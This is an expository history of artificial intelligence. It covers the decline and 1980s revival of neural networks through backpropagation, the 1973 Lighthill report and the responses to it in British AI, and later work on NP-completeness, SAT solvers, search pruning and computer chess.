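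The SRI group built the largest machine of the period, Minos, with money from the US Army. It had 6,600 adjustable weights. In one test it had to sort 75 images of map symbols into 15 categories. A projector fault ended the experiment after 75 passes through the set, when Minos was still making about five errors per pass on the same images it had trained on. Charles Rosen, one of the group's leaders, recalled that the money was running out and "it was getting harder to do a little more each time". The group hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach them LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI. They then spent a year and a half to two years persuading ARPA to pay for a mobile robot, Shakey. Rosen said their background in perceptrons made this harder because some of the people they had to convince disliked perceptrons.

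Rosenblatt continued his work but could not raise enough money for the large machines he wanted. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research told Olazaran that his office had $40,000 or $50,000 to offer, whereas ARPA could provide hundreds of thousands or even millions. ARPA never supported Rosenblatt on that scale because, in Denicoff's view, he wasn't promising a large practical benefit. A colleague at Cornell remembered Rosenblatt having hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and said the money disappeared after the Mansfield Amendment restricted military funding of research. Rosenblatt's other projects, on memory and astronomy, may explain the difference. He was still working on Tobermory, a perceptron he hoped would see, hear and speak, in the years before he died in a sailing accident on his 43rd birthday in 1971.

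### Technical failure or closure

Sociologists of science call it "closure" when researchers treat a dispute as settled and the losing side is no longer heard or funded. Olazaran argues that scientists can always interpret a result in more than one way, so evidence alone never ends a dispute. On this view, researchers agree on which theory is technically superior once the dispute has closed, so that superiority cannot be the reason it closed. He thinks Minsky and Papert won because they had powerful support from the symbolic AI laboratories, ARPA's money and the digital computer.

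There is good evidence that the contest over neural networks was partly about resources. Minsky said that neural network researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines", and that this was when he and Papert set out to establish what the machines could do. In *One AI or Many?* (1988), Papert admitted to "some hostility" behind the research, and to a belief that misleading projects were wasting funds. The two began their study in about 1963, and their arguments circulated for years before *Perceptrons* appeared, so the arguments could have influenced people who left in 1965. Access to equipment was also unequal, since ARPA's favoured laboratories had the best computers, while SRI did not get a computer for its network experiments until 1964.

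But a plainer explanation is that the networks did not yet work. Rosenblatt, Widrow and the SRI group all wanted networks to succeed and had funding for several years, but none of them found a dependable way to train more than one layer. Widrow moved to a field where his own learning rule gave better results, without anyone having argued him out of neural networks. Olazaran records these failures in detail, but his theory gives them little causal role because it rules out technical merit as a cause of closure before he examines the case. His interviews support the plainer explanation more than he acknowledges.

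Symbolic AI also looked like strong competition for neural networks. Berkeley (1997), in *A Revisionist History of Connectionism*, points to programs such as STUDENT, which solved algebra problems written in a restricted form of English. Minsky's claim that STUDENT understood English now seems highly misleading, but no neural network had done anything as impressive. Berkeley also objects to casting Minsky as a villain. Minsky built a learning network in 1951, wrote his doctoral thesis on the subject, and published a theorem about what networks can compute as late as 1972. However, Berkeley's claim that there was relatively little antagonism early on is hard to reconcile with Papert's admission, or with the public quarrels between Minsky and Rosenblatt that people in computing remembered as "great spectator sport".

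Technical failure explains less well why few people tried again in the 1970s. Some researchers in Europe, Japan and the United States continued, but mostly with more interest in psychology and the brain than in AI. The experience of Paul Werbos, then a doctoral student at Harvard, suggests what discouraged others. By the early 1970s he had a method that could train several layers. He told Olazaran that he took it to Minsky in 1970 or 1971, explained that it got around the conclusions of *Perceptrons*, and received no encouragement. He said his thesis committee then told him that a version for multilayer perceptrons was too slight for a doctorate. His 1974 thesis instead applied the method to forecasting in political science.

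Werbos had an interest in telling the story this way, but Minsky partly confirmed it. Minsky brought up the idea before Olazaran had mentioned Werbos, and said he had not considered it practical because it needed too many repetitions and he expected such methods to get stuck on poor solutions. Those were real objections that a trial could have tested, but none of the well-funded laboratories ran one. The closure of the debate seems to have mattered most. The researchers of the 1960s left neural networks mainly because they could not solve the training problem, but by the time someone brought a possible solution, most of AI had stopped looking for one.

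### Backpropagation and the revival

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published backpropagation, the method that brought neural networks back into AI. It trains a network with several layers by passing error signals backward through them. The method required a change in the network's units as well as a new learning rule.

Rosenblatt's units were either on or off. A small change in a weight usually left such a unit's output exactly the same, so there was no sign of whether the change had helped. Rumelhart and his colleagues used units whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1:

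o = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

Here s is the weighted sum of the unit's inputs minus the threshold. Every small change in a weight now changes the output slightly, and one can calculate whether it increases or decreases the error.

The learning rule starts by giving each output unit *k* an error signal, which depends on the difference between its desired output d_k and its actual output o_k:

δ_k = o_k(1 − o_k)(d_k − o_k)

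The factor o_k(1 − o_k) is the slope of the curve. It is largest when the output is 0.5, so the rule makes the biggest changes to units that are still undecided. Each hidden unit *j* then receives a share of the error from every output unit it feeds, in proportion to the weight w_kj of the connection between them:

δ_j = o_j(1 − o_j) Σ_k δ_k w_kj

Finally, each weight changes by η × δ × o, where δ is the receiving unit's error signal and o is the sending unit's output. This corrects the hidden units even though nobody has specified what they should detect. Researchers had lacked a way to do this since Rosenblatt.

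Backpropagation had a long history. Rosenblatt described a "back-propagating error correction procedure" in 1962, but had no quantitative theory of how it would perform. Arthur Bryson and Yu-Chi Ho published a mathematically similar method in control engineering in 1969, and Werbos followed in 1974. David Parker and Yann LeCun each arrived at similar techniques around 1985, apparently independently of Rumelhart's group.

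The first results were on small problems, and researchers disagreed about what they meant. A network with one hidden unit learned exclusive-or after 2,232 presentations of the examples, and another network learned the parity of four inputs after 45,200. Rumelhart and his colleagues concluded that they had answered Minsky and Papert's challenge and that the pessimism about multilayer networks was "misplaced". Minsky and Papert asked in the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons* whether 45,200 trials for four inputs was a good result or a bad one.

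Larger demonstrations soon followed, including NETtalk, a network built by Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg that learned to pronounce English text. After training on 1,024 words, it reached 95 per cent accuracy on those words and 78 per cent on a further passage from the same speaker. DECtalk, a commercial system with hand-written rules, still performed better, but it drew on many years of research, whereas NETtalk was built in a summer.

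Researchers returned to neural networks quickly. A 1985 meeting on the subject had 60 participants, and a 1987 conference in San Diego had 1,500. At a 1986 meeting in Utah, a speaker mentioned Widrow's work from the early 1960s without realising he was in the room, and Widrow had to raise his hand and introduce himself. In October 1987 DARPA, which had backed symbolic AI for a quarter of a century, began a study of neural networks and put Widrow in charge. The study's 1988 report described applications such as speech and the recognition of sonar targets.

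Papert attributed the revival to a change in intellectual fashion, including a new taste for holistic ways of thinking, rather than to better technology. He pointed out that the influential demonstrations ran on small computers and "could have been done in 1970 with ease". If he was right about the computers, his argument also counts against the earlier rejection, because researchers could have tested backpropagation on small problems about fifteen years sooner. Lack of interest was a large part of the reason they didn't.

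Minsky and Papert gave different accounts of their part in this. In 1981, before the revival, Minsky told the New Yorker that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and "our book put a stop to those". He thought the book had been too good, because it left students nothing easy to prove. By 1988 Papert was complaining that AI researchers had misused the book as proof that all neural networks were bad, even though more than half of it described surprising things that perceptrons could do. Minsky reportedly told a conference that year that he regretted the book's chilling effect.

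Minsky and Papert still had doubts in the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*. They argued that backpropagation was a form of hill-climbing, meaning that it improves a network in small steps, and that hill-climbing methods had always worked on easy problems and become impractical on large ones. Papert warned that networks "scale very badly" and that the new movement relied on toy-sized problems. They described the evidence fairly, since nobody had yet trained a large network on a hard task. Their forecast was wrong, but this became clear only after more than twenty years, during which neural networks fell out of favour a second time. Developers now use backpropagation to train language models with many billions of weights, and the larger models have generally performed better.

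## The Lighthill report and British AI, 1971–1983

In 1971, British AI depended on one funder, the Science Research Council, and the field's leading group worked in Edinburgh. That year the council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill to review the field. Lighthill held the Lucasian chair of applied mathematics at Cambridge and was famous for his work on fluid dynamics, but he had never worked on AI. He finished his report in July 1972, and the council published it in April 1973. He supported research on automation and on the brain, but saw no good case for the work meant to connect them, which included most of what AI researchers considered central to their subject.

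### The quarrel at Edinburgh

Donald Michie started the Edinburgh group in a flat in 1963. He had worked with the codebreakers at Bletchley Park during the war and had come to believe that people could build machines that think and learn. He later recruited two scientists from Cambridge, the psychologist Richard Gregory and the theoretical chemist Christopher Longuet-Higgins. Howe (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, recalls that the three disagreed from the outset about what AI was for. Michie wanted design principles for intelligent robots, while the other two wanted computer models of the human mind. Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, adds that the group also quarrelled over administrative duties and access to computers. Gregory left for Bristol in 1970, and the university put the remaining groups under a steering committee, but this did not ease the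 conflict.

The group still produced good work. Its programming language, POP-2, supported much of British AI, and by 1973 its robot Freddy II could pick parts out of a heap and assemble them. But Edinburgh was pressing the council for a PDP-10, the American computer that most US AI laboratories used, and the council seems to have worried about the cost.

Howe thinks the council commissioned the review because it had heard about the quarrel. The official reason, which Lighthill gave in his introduction, was that AI grant applications were increasing and came from so many disciplines that the council needed a general view of the field.

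### Automation, the brain and the "bridge"

Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories by its long-term purpose. Category A, advanced automation, aimed to replace people with machines at specific tasks such as reading printed characters, translating, assembling products or working out the structure of a chemical. Category C, computer-based study of the central nervous system, included models of particular parts of the brain and theories of how people see, remember and use language. He thought both categories had clear aims and a respectable, though disappointing, record.

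The B in Category B stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". Lighthill used "robot" to mean any device or program that mimics human abilities without doing a useful job. This included programs with no body, which could play chess, solve puzzles or stack imaginary blocks on an imaginary table. Researchers justified this work by what it could contribute to automation and to the study of the brain, so Lighthill judged it by those contributions and found few.

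He also offered a psychological explanation for the popularity of robots, suggesting that men might build them to compensate for being unable to give birth. This would explain why robots played with toy bricks and picture books. He called the hypothesis highly uncertain.

The boundaries between the categories were unclear. John McCarthy considered chess programs part of category A, but Lighthill discussed them under B. This mattered because Lighthill recommended supporting two of the categories but not the third.

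### The case against general-purpose programs

Lighthill's main argument was that AI programs could not be both general and able to solve large problems. A program that used general methods would fail on any large problem because of combinatorial explosion. The alternative was to use detailed human knowledge of one subject, but then the program would not be general.

Lighthill's best example of a failed general method was theorem proving. In first-order logic, the standard system, a systematic search will eventually find a proof of any statement that follows from a set of axioms. In the 1950s and early 1960s, this result encouraged researchers to hope for a machine that could reason about anything, given the right axioms. But there is no useful limit on how long the search will take.

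Lighthill described the explosion in terms of how much a program knows, rather than how many moves it looks ahead, as in the earlier chess example. Suppose a program must find which three of its facts together answer a question. With 20 facts, there are 1,140 sets of three. With 2,000 facts, there are about 1.3 billion, so a hundred times as much knowledge means more than a million times as many combinations. If the answer depends on six of the 2,000 facts, the number rises to roughly 10^17. A program that works well on a table-top with a few blocks may therefore be useless in an office or a kitchen.

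The programs that did work contained a lot of human knowledge. DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of molecules from measurements of their fragments, relied on an extremely careful study of how structure and fragments are related. Chess programs scored positions with a formula that people had worked out from their own experience of the game. The best programs played as well as a good county club player in England. Lighthill credited this to the people who had written the formula, and said the computer contributed "its speed, reliability and biddability".

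Lighthill concluded from this that each successful program belonged to the subject whose knowledge it used. He counted DENDRAL as a contribution to chemistry and a model of the visual cortex as one to neurobiology. The general-purpose program that would have justified treating AI as a single field seemed to him "as remote as ever".

A program might escape the dilemma by learning the knowledge it needs. Lighthill thought this hopeless for the time being. Programs that learned to recognise spoken words from one speaker after another seemed feasible only for tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits. That was a fair description of existing programs, but the rest of his case depended on the claim that learning must fail on larger problems, and he had no argument for it. His conclusion about funding also needed a further step, because if nobody knew how to make programs general, a council could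 reasonably pay for more research on that question.

### SHRDLU

The best evidence against Lighthill was SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd had written for his doctorate at MIT. A user typed ordinary English sentences about a simulated table of coloured blocks. SHRDLU stacked or moved the blocks on request, queried impossible or ambiguous orders, and answered questions about the current or earlier state of the table. Lighthill acknowledged that some researchers would have shared his view of category B until they read Winograd's thesis, and he devoted a postscript to it.

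SHRDLU used knowledge of the world to interpret sentences, the kind of task that Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had thought beyond a machine. An order such as "put the pyramid on the block in the box" can mean putting the pyramid that is on the block into the box, or putting the pyramid onto the block that is in the box. A program with a complete description of the table can check which reading fits. Bar-Hillel had said that nobody could write the encyclopedia a translator needs, but Winograd could write one that covered only a table and some blocks.

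Lighthill praised the thesis warmly and contrasted its prose with the "depressingly turgid" style of most AI papers. But he argued against drawing larger conclusions from it. A large computer and very sophisticated programming had been barely enough for a slow conversation about blocks. The program could settle ambiguities by proving theorems because there was so little on the table to prove theorems about. He wrote that any extension to a much wider subject would be "opposed violently by the combinatorial explosion".

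These were good reasons for caution, and nobody had a program that did the same in a larger world. Lighthill's other argument was less fair. He accepted that SHRDLU was a successful robot in his sense, but held that its real importance was for the study of human language, in category C. Crediting category B's best work to category C is bound to make B look barren.

### Lighthill's forecasts

Lighthill declined to speculate beyond the end of the century. For the years until then, his report contains a number of predictions, some firmer than others:

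- AI would break up as a field. Work on automation would join control engineering and the industries that used it, and work on the brain would join psychology and neurobiology.
- Robot-building for its own sake would keep disappointing people, and would lose first its prestige and then its funding.
- Highly general systems that manage a large store of knowledge by learning would not appear in the twentieth century. Lighthill gave this as the usual conclusion of people who had studied the work on problem solving.
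- Automation projects would succeed to the extent that they used detailed knowledge of a particular problem. Factory assembly was one of the most promising areas.
- The outlook was poor for machine translation versatile enough to have commercial value.
- Robots had "negligible hope" of approaching human coordination of hand and eye.
- The 1970s were "not the right decade" to begin research on programs that would use natural language to teach a substantial subject.
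- Computer use of natural language might prove impractical for any extensive subject.

Lighthill set these against forecasts that "able and respected scientists" had sent him by letter. The possibilities they mentioned included an all-purpose intelligence with as much knowledge as a person in the 1980s, and machine intelligence that exceeded human intelligence by 2000. He thought such letters justified comparing AI's results with its early promises, even though many researchers had since become more modest.

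### Four replies

The council printed four comments with the report, and they were far from a united defence of AI.

Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at the University of Sussex, wrote the longest reply. He proposed that the B in Lighthill's category B should stand for "basic" research, whose aim was to find the general principles of intelligent behaviour in animals and machines. Defined this way, category B needed no justification from the other two categories. Sutherland argued that robots were useful because they exposed problems that people had been solving for the machine without noticing. For example, researchers realised how messy an ordinary image is only when they connected a camera to a computer. He also denied that SHRDLU was a lone success, since Winograd had used programming languages and ideas that others in category B had developed over ten years.

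Like McCarthy, Sutherland replied that heuristics existed to deal with the combinatorial explosion. He called Lighthill's doubt that heuristics could cope with large stores of knowledge "almost an act of faith", because nobody could yet know. This was a strong reply, but it also applied to optimists, and Sutherland admitted that no solution was in sight for getting programs to create their own heuristics.

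Sutherland was less helpful to his British colleagues. He wrote that Britain had little first-class basic AI research and that much of the British work was about seven years behind the main American laboratories. He thought it would not be worthwhile to spend a large sum at once, such as £1 million, because there were too few good people to fund. He recommended sending young researchers to the United States, buying a PDP-10, and supporting capable individuals generously for five to seven years.

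Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, basically agreed with Lighthill. AI researchers often defended category B by its useful by-products, and Needham replied that many of these had come from elsewhere. Sutherland had presented the idea that a program cannot finish analysing a sentence's grammar before it starts on the meaning as a recent insight. Needham had first met this idea sixteen years earlier, in computational linguistics, and it was not new then. He suggested that if there was any ground between studying intelligence and automating useful work, it lay in making machines do "complicated and useless things". He nevertheless thought that the AI label covered too many different activities for any single policy, and that it would be equally disastrous for the council to decide that AI as a whole was bad or to give it "privileged access to the money tap".

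Needham also mentioned an exception to Lighthill's view that heuristics were just stored human knowledge. This was a theorem that Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael had proved at SRI in the 1960s. Their method searches for the cheapest route to a goal. For each point *n* it has reached, it calculates

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of getting to that point and h(n) is an estimate of the cost still to come. It always continues from the point with the lowest total. If the estimate is never too high, the method is guaranteed to find a cheapest route. On a road map, the straight-line distance to the destination is a suitable estimate, because no road can be shorter. The theorem applies to route-finding, puzzles and any other problem of the same form, so it is a general principle about heuristics. But somebody still has to supply the estimate, and Needham doubted that there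 were many more such principles to find.

Longuet-Higgins, still at Edinburgh, praised Lighthill for asking what AI was supposed to achieve. He thought AI's main scientific value lay in expressing theories of human thought precisely enough to run them on a computer, and he proposed the name "cognitive science" for the sciences it would enrich. Bushell describes him as firmly on Lighthill's side, which is true of his views on robots and on AI as a technology. But he objected that Lighthill cared too much about the brain's hardware and too little about its software. He also had some sympathy with Sutherland's "basic" research, because tasks as different as playing chess and reading an aunt's handwriting seemed to require the same general skill.

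That left Michie as the only contributor who defended British work in category B. He compared robots to wind tunnels. The bridge between aircraft engineering and the study of birds is aerodynamics, not the wind tunnel, which is equipment for testing aerodynamic theory. In the same way, he argued, robots were equipment for testing a theory of intelligence that was still primitive. Lighthill's list of about fifty names included McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and other leading Americans, but Michie complained that Lighthill had only read their papers and had not asked for their opinions. American research was at least twenty times the size of Britain's, so this was a serious omission in a survey of the field.

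### McCarthy and the television debate

McCarthy, writing from Stanford, thought Lighthill had left out AI's main subject. In his review, McCarthy defined that subject as the study of problem solving itself, independent of any application and of how brains do it. For example, playing chess seems to require looking ahead whether the player is a person or a computer, so one can study looking ahead in general.

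McCarthy used chess to show why this study needed experiments. Lighthill had attributed a chess program's skill to its formula for scoring positions. The first chess programmers had assumed the same, but experience showed that choosing which moves to examine mattered more. Programs usually blundered because they had failed to examine the right line of play, and newer programs often had simpler scoring formulas than older ones. McCarthy had bet £250 that programs would play better than "experienced amateur" standard by 1978.

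McCarthy also had a good answer to Lighthill's example of automatic landing. Conventional engineering worked there because radio signals gave the aircraft's exact position relative to a straight, empty runway. Landing on an unmarked dirt strip that might have "cows or potholes or muddy places on it" would require AI, as would driving a car in ordinary traffic. He admitted that AI was not nearly ready to drive in traffic.

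McCarthy's criticisms of his own field were in some ways more useful than Lighthill's, because they were about how people did the research. Many papers had what he called the "look ma, no hands" disease. They reported that a computer had done something new without explaining which mechanism was responsible or what else it could do. Other researchers worked only on theories that suited existing mathematics. Occasionally someone invented a general scheme, such as Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, and published predictions that would have come true only if the scheme had been as powerful as its inventor believed. McCarthy wished these inventors would express their hopes "in a more guarded form". Overall, he judged AI "only moderately successful", with solid progress coming faster than in most social sciences and slower than in many physical ones.

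In mid-1973, the BBC staged a debate at the Royal Institution in London for a series called *Controversy*. In the series' format, one speaker defended a provocative thesis before a panel of opponents and an audience (Cole, 2017). Lighthill's thesis was in the programme's title, *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*. His opponents were Michie, McCarthy and Gregory. According to Maize's *How to fail and be successful*, Lighthill spoke from a raised platform while the other three sat below him.

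McCarthy prepared notes for the debate, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973). He planned to argue that Lighthill would be refuted if there were real questions about intellectual mechanisms that experiments could help to answer. To defend work on chess, he borrowed a Soviet scientist's comparison with the fruit fly, which geneticists study because it breeds quickly, and added, "Would Lighthill advocate doing genetics on elephants?" In answer to the theory about childbirth, he wrote that it might be more fruitful to psychoanalyse the decision to have a hydrodynamicist analyse AI. Under the heading "Legitimate beefs against AI", he repeated that too few experimenters tried to contribute to a theory.

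McCarthy (1974) later wrote to the producer that the editing was fair, but he regretted the removal of Lighthill's remark that his own field, hydrodynamics, was also to some extent played out. McCarthy thought viewers who knew more about physics than about AI could have used the remark to judge how pessimistic Lighthill tended to be. This was sensible, because a forecaster's pessimism about one field is less informative if he is pessimistic about every field.

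### How the review became policy

Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, used Lighthill's and Michie's private papers to find out why the Lighthill report, a short review by an outsider, changed the field when such reviews usually don't.

Agar concludes that the council gave a "preliminary steer" to a report that was supposed to be independent. Lighthill needed little steering, because he had held throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. According to an obituary that Agar cites, he delayed a famous paper on the noise of air flows for sixteen months to rewrite it in a form that engine designers would understand. With these convictions, he was always likely to favour automation over robots that stacked toy bricks. The council paid him £491.40 for 39 days' work.

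Thomas Haigh makes a stronger claim in Communications of the ACM, writing that the council commissioned the report "with the specific intent of justifying the withdrawal of funding" from Michie's laboratory. He cites Agar's research, but Agar did not conclude this. A steer is weaker evidence of that intent than an instruction would be, and the council also had ordinary reasons to want advice about an expensive, contentious field. Haigh may still be right about what some officials hoped for.

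Michie had few allies when the report arrived. Gregory had left Edinburgh, and Longuet-Higgins largely agreed with Lighthill. The sociologist James Fleck, whom Agar quotes, thought that AI's publicity and its freedom from teaching had made other departments hostile. Michie had early warning because someone sent him the first 35 pages of the paper Flowers was submitting to the council. He wrote a detailed critique in August 1972 but never published it. In the spring of 1973, Nilsson and ten other American researchers wrote to Flowers, as did Charles Rosen of SRI.

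Lighthill's categories may have come from Michie. In a survey of British computing in 1964, Michie drew the field as a dumb-bell, with automation at one end, computer-based brain research at the other, and a bridge between them labelled with a question mark. Agar thinks the two pictures are so similar that Lighthill must have drawn on Michie's, directly or indirectly.

The categories also gave the council a reason to split its funding for AI. Lighthill wrote that without category B, automation and brain research would deserve completely separate treatment. Michie had himself suggested dividing responsibility between the council's engineering and science boards, but he wanted to preserve the search for general principles. A division by application would have given no board a particular reason to pay for that search.

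### British AI after the report

In 1974 a University of Edinburgh committee recommended keeping AI, but under a new structure. The university created a single Department of Artificial Intelligence and moved Michie into a separate research unit. Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex. Howe, who led the new department from 1977, describes a decade of useful work on a small scale, including undergraduate courses and research on how children learn. David Warren developed Edinburgh Prolog, a version of the logic programming language Prolog.

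Good figures for the cuts are scarce. Bushell writes that money for basic AI research in Britain "dried up quickly", and Bundy (2019), in *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence*, remembers a drastic reduction from his time as a young researcher at Edinburgh. Neither Howe nor Bushell gives a total for the grants before or after. Howe does record that the department had only four academic staff when money returned in 1983. Some of that shrinkage came from the reorganisation and from departures that the quarrel had made likely anyway. Research also continued at Sussex and Essex, so accounts in which Lighthill ended British AI altogether go too far. (Bundy thinks the report reduced funding in other countries as well, which is much more doubtful.)

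Official opinion changed in 1982. A meeting that September reviewed research on "intelligent knowledge-based systems", a new name that covered expert systems and avoided the words "artificial intelligence". The research council accepted the meeting's findings. In October, Needham, who had backed Lighthill nine years earlier, wrote a paper on British AI research with the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer. They recommended that Edinburgh receive a "significant upgrading of its staff and facilities".

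Lighthill was still defending his report in November 1982, when he wrote to John Kingman, the council's chairman, that it had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish". According to Agar, Lighthill credited the atmosphere the report created with letting the university rearrange its research while Michie "moved to the sidelines". The letter shows that Lighthill welcomed Michie's loss of influence, but he wrote it ten years later, so it is weak evidence of what he or the council intended in 1972.

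The new money came through the Alvey programme, which the government launched in 1983 to fund joint projects between companies and universities in advanced information technology. *AI winter*, an archived encyclopedia article, gives its budget as £350 million and describes it as a response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government plan to build a new kind of computer for AI. AI received only part of this sum, but Edinburgh's department grew from 4 academic staff to 15. According to Howe, Edinburgh Prolog had strongly influenced the Japanese project, so British research on machine reasoning, done when funding was scarce, indirectly helped bring about the new funding.

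The Alvey programme's emphasis on industry suited Lighthill's views. Agar quotes Lighthill's 1982 complaint about people who wanted AI to "dabble in the neurosciences", a thriving field, when British industry was struggling. When *Machine Intelligence News* interviewed him in 1986, the headline quoted his own assessment, "The development of AI has been very much as I forecast".

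## How the combinatorial explosion argument fared after 1973

While James Lighthill was preparing his report, computer scientists were finding better support for its main argument than he had. Lighthill pointed out that the combinations a program must consider multiply as its knowledge grows, and his critics replied that heuristics could deal with this. Neither side had a theory of which problems allow a shortcut. Stephen Cook in Toronto and Richard Karp in Berkeley had published the beginnings of one in 1971 and 1972, but Lighthill did not mention it.

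### Easy to check, hard to solve

Suppose a host has to seat 100 guests at ten tables, and some pairs of guests refuse to share a table. Anyone can check a finished plan in a few minutes, but finding one that works may mean trying an enormous number of plans, and it may be that none works.

Complexity theory compares such tasks by how fast the work grows with the size of the problem, *n*. A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as n² or n³. If *n* is 100, a machine that takes a million steps a second finishes n³ steps in one second, but needs about 4 × 10^16 years for 2^n steps. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one that quickly.

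Cook's paper, *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures*, was about satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true. The formula combines true-or-false variables using "and", "or" and "not", and *n* variables allow 2^n choices of values. Cook proved that a computer can translate every problem in NP into this one in polynomial time. The translated formula describes, step by step, the run of a program that checks a proposed solution, and it can be made true exactly when some solution passes the check. A fast method for satisfiability would therefore give a fast method for the seating plan and every other problem in NP. Karp listed 21 problems with this property, called NP-completeness, including the search for a round trip that visits every point of a network once.

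Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for an NP-complete problem or proved that none exists. This question, known as P versus NP, was still open in December 2026. Most complexity theorists expect that there is no such method.

Many AI problems turned out to be at least as hard as NP-complete problems because they are so general. A planning program, for example, must choose actions so that many conditions hold at once, and one can rewrite any satisfiability formula as a planning task. Some problems are even harder. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect play in chess, extended to boards of any size, takes exponential time whether or not P equals NP. Thomas Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, quotes the AI researcher Michael Wooldridge's summary that the key problems in planning, learning and reasoning all seemed to be "NP-complete (or worse)". Haigh thinks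 this dashed hopes of ingenious breakthroughs. Prestige also shifted from AI to theory. After Newell and Simon won the Turing Award in 1975, no one won it for AI for another 19 years, while nine theorists did, including Cook and Karp.

These results made Lighthill's dilemma more precise. If P and NP differ, no method that covers all these problems can always be both fast and correct. Most of the progress since 1973 has come from accepting methods that are sometimes slow or sometimes wrong.

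### Satisfiability solvers

NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Every method for satisfiability may have to be slow on some formulas, but those formulas can be rare in practice.

A solver given the conditions "A or B", "not B or C" and "not C or A" might start by guessing that A is false. B must then be true by the first condition, C by the second and A by the third, which contradicts the guess. So A must be true, and the solver has ruled out half of the eight possible combinations of true and false without listing them. In a long formula, it traces each contradiction back to the guesses that caused it and adds a new condition forbidding those guesses together. A new condition on *k* variables excludes one in every 2^k combinations, so a condition on three variables excludes an eighth of them, even in a formula with a million variables.

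João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah built a solver that learned new conditions in this way in 1996. Engineers now use its descendants to check chip designs, and these solvers can handle formulas with more than a million variables. In 2016 the mathematicians Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used one to find out whether the whole numbers can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² are all the same colour. Such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. There are 2^7825 ways to colour that many numbers, a figure with more than 2,300 digits. The solver ruled all of them out in about two days on 800 processor cores.

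SAT solvers still struggle with some short formulas. One example is the claim that eleven pigeons can fit into ten holes with no two sharing. A person can see that this is false by counting, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution, the kind of reasoning most solvers use, needs exponentially more steps to refute it as the number of pigeons grows. A solver that can count avoids the difficulty, though Lighthill could fairly have said that the ability to count is knowledge about the problem that a person supplied.

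### Pruning, and answers that are good enough

Alpha-beta search, which chess programmers were already using when Lighthill wrote, skips most of a search without changing its result. Suppose a program has found one move that keeps the game level and starts to examine a second. If the first opponent reply it checks wins the program's queen for nothing, it can reject the second move without checking the other replies, because they cannot make that move any better.

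The saving is largest when the program happens to examine the best moves first. With *b* choices at each step and *d* steps, it then examines only

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

sequences instead of b^d. (The brackets round d/2 up and down.) The exponent halves because proving that a move is good means considering every reply, but only one good answer to each reply. For six steps of chess, 35^6, or about 1.8 billion sequences, shrinks to 85,749. A machine that checks a million sequences a second needs less than a tenth of a second for this, instead of half an hour. If the moves come in random order, roughly b^(3d/4) sequences remain, or about nine million. So a program benefits from good guesses about which moves to try first, and a bad guess costs it only time.

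Even with pruning, the search still grows exponentially. Pruning at best doubles the depth a program can reach, so a millionfold increase in speed adds fewer than four steps to a full search and, at best, nearly eight to a pruned one.

For many tasks, a good answer is enough. The travelling salesman problem, which is at least as hard as NP-complete problems, asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. In 1973 Shen Lin and Brian Kernighan of Bell Laboratories published a heuristic that starts with any tour and repeatedly replaces a few of its links to make it shorter. The final tour is usually within a few per cent of the shortest possible length. Keld Helsgaun, a Danish computer scientist, later applied an improved version to a map of 1.9 million towns. Other researchers calculated a lower bound on the length of any tour, and Helsgaun's best tour was less than 0.05 per cent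 above it.

Training neural networks also depends on accepting good answers without a guarantee that they are the best. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that, even for a network of just three units, deciding whether any weights fit every training example is NP-complete. Backpropagation isn't guaranteed to find such weights, but in practice it often finds ones that work well. Settling for a good answer does not always help, though. In the 1990s, Johan Håstad and others proved that for some problems even getting close to the best answer is NP-hard.

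### Chess by search

In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess master, bet McCarthy £250 that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. Levy won the bet in 1978 by defeating Chess 4.7, the leading program, 3½ to 1½ in Toronto.

McCarthy had also expected master-level play to need "more than just improving the present methods of searching trees". He thought programs would have to recognise patterns that correspond to chess ideas, and to divide a position into smaller problems. McCarthy was one of AI's strongest defenders, but he was wrong about this limit in chess. Belle, a machine that Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built at Bell Laboratories, reached master standard in 1983, mainly by searching faster on special hardware. The program Deep Thought beat Levy 4–0 in 1989.

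Thompson had found out why search worked so well by playing versions of Belle against one another that differed only in how many steps they looked ahead. Each extra step added roughly 200 rating points, an advantage that lets a player score about three points out of four. Each step also multiplied the work by about six, even with good pruning, but computers were getting exponentially faster, which largely offset the extra work. Chess programs therefore improved at a fairly steady rate. Lighthill had not considered how much a little more depth might improve play.

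In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. Deep Blue could examine up to 200 million positions a second and scored them using about 8,000 features, which its engineers had designed and tuned with the help of grandmasters. It still worked the way Lighthill had described chess programs in 1972, with human knowledge in the scoring formula and speed from the machine, but it could now beat anyone.

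### Go and learned heuristics

This approach worked poorly for Go. A player has about 250 moves to choose from at each turn, so even perfect pruning leaves some 31 million sequences after six moves, and nobody could write a good formula for evaluating positions. McCarthy had written that a successful Go program would certainly have to break a problem into subproblems.

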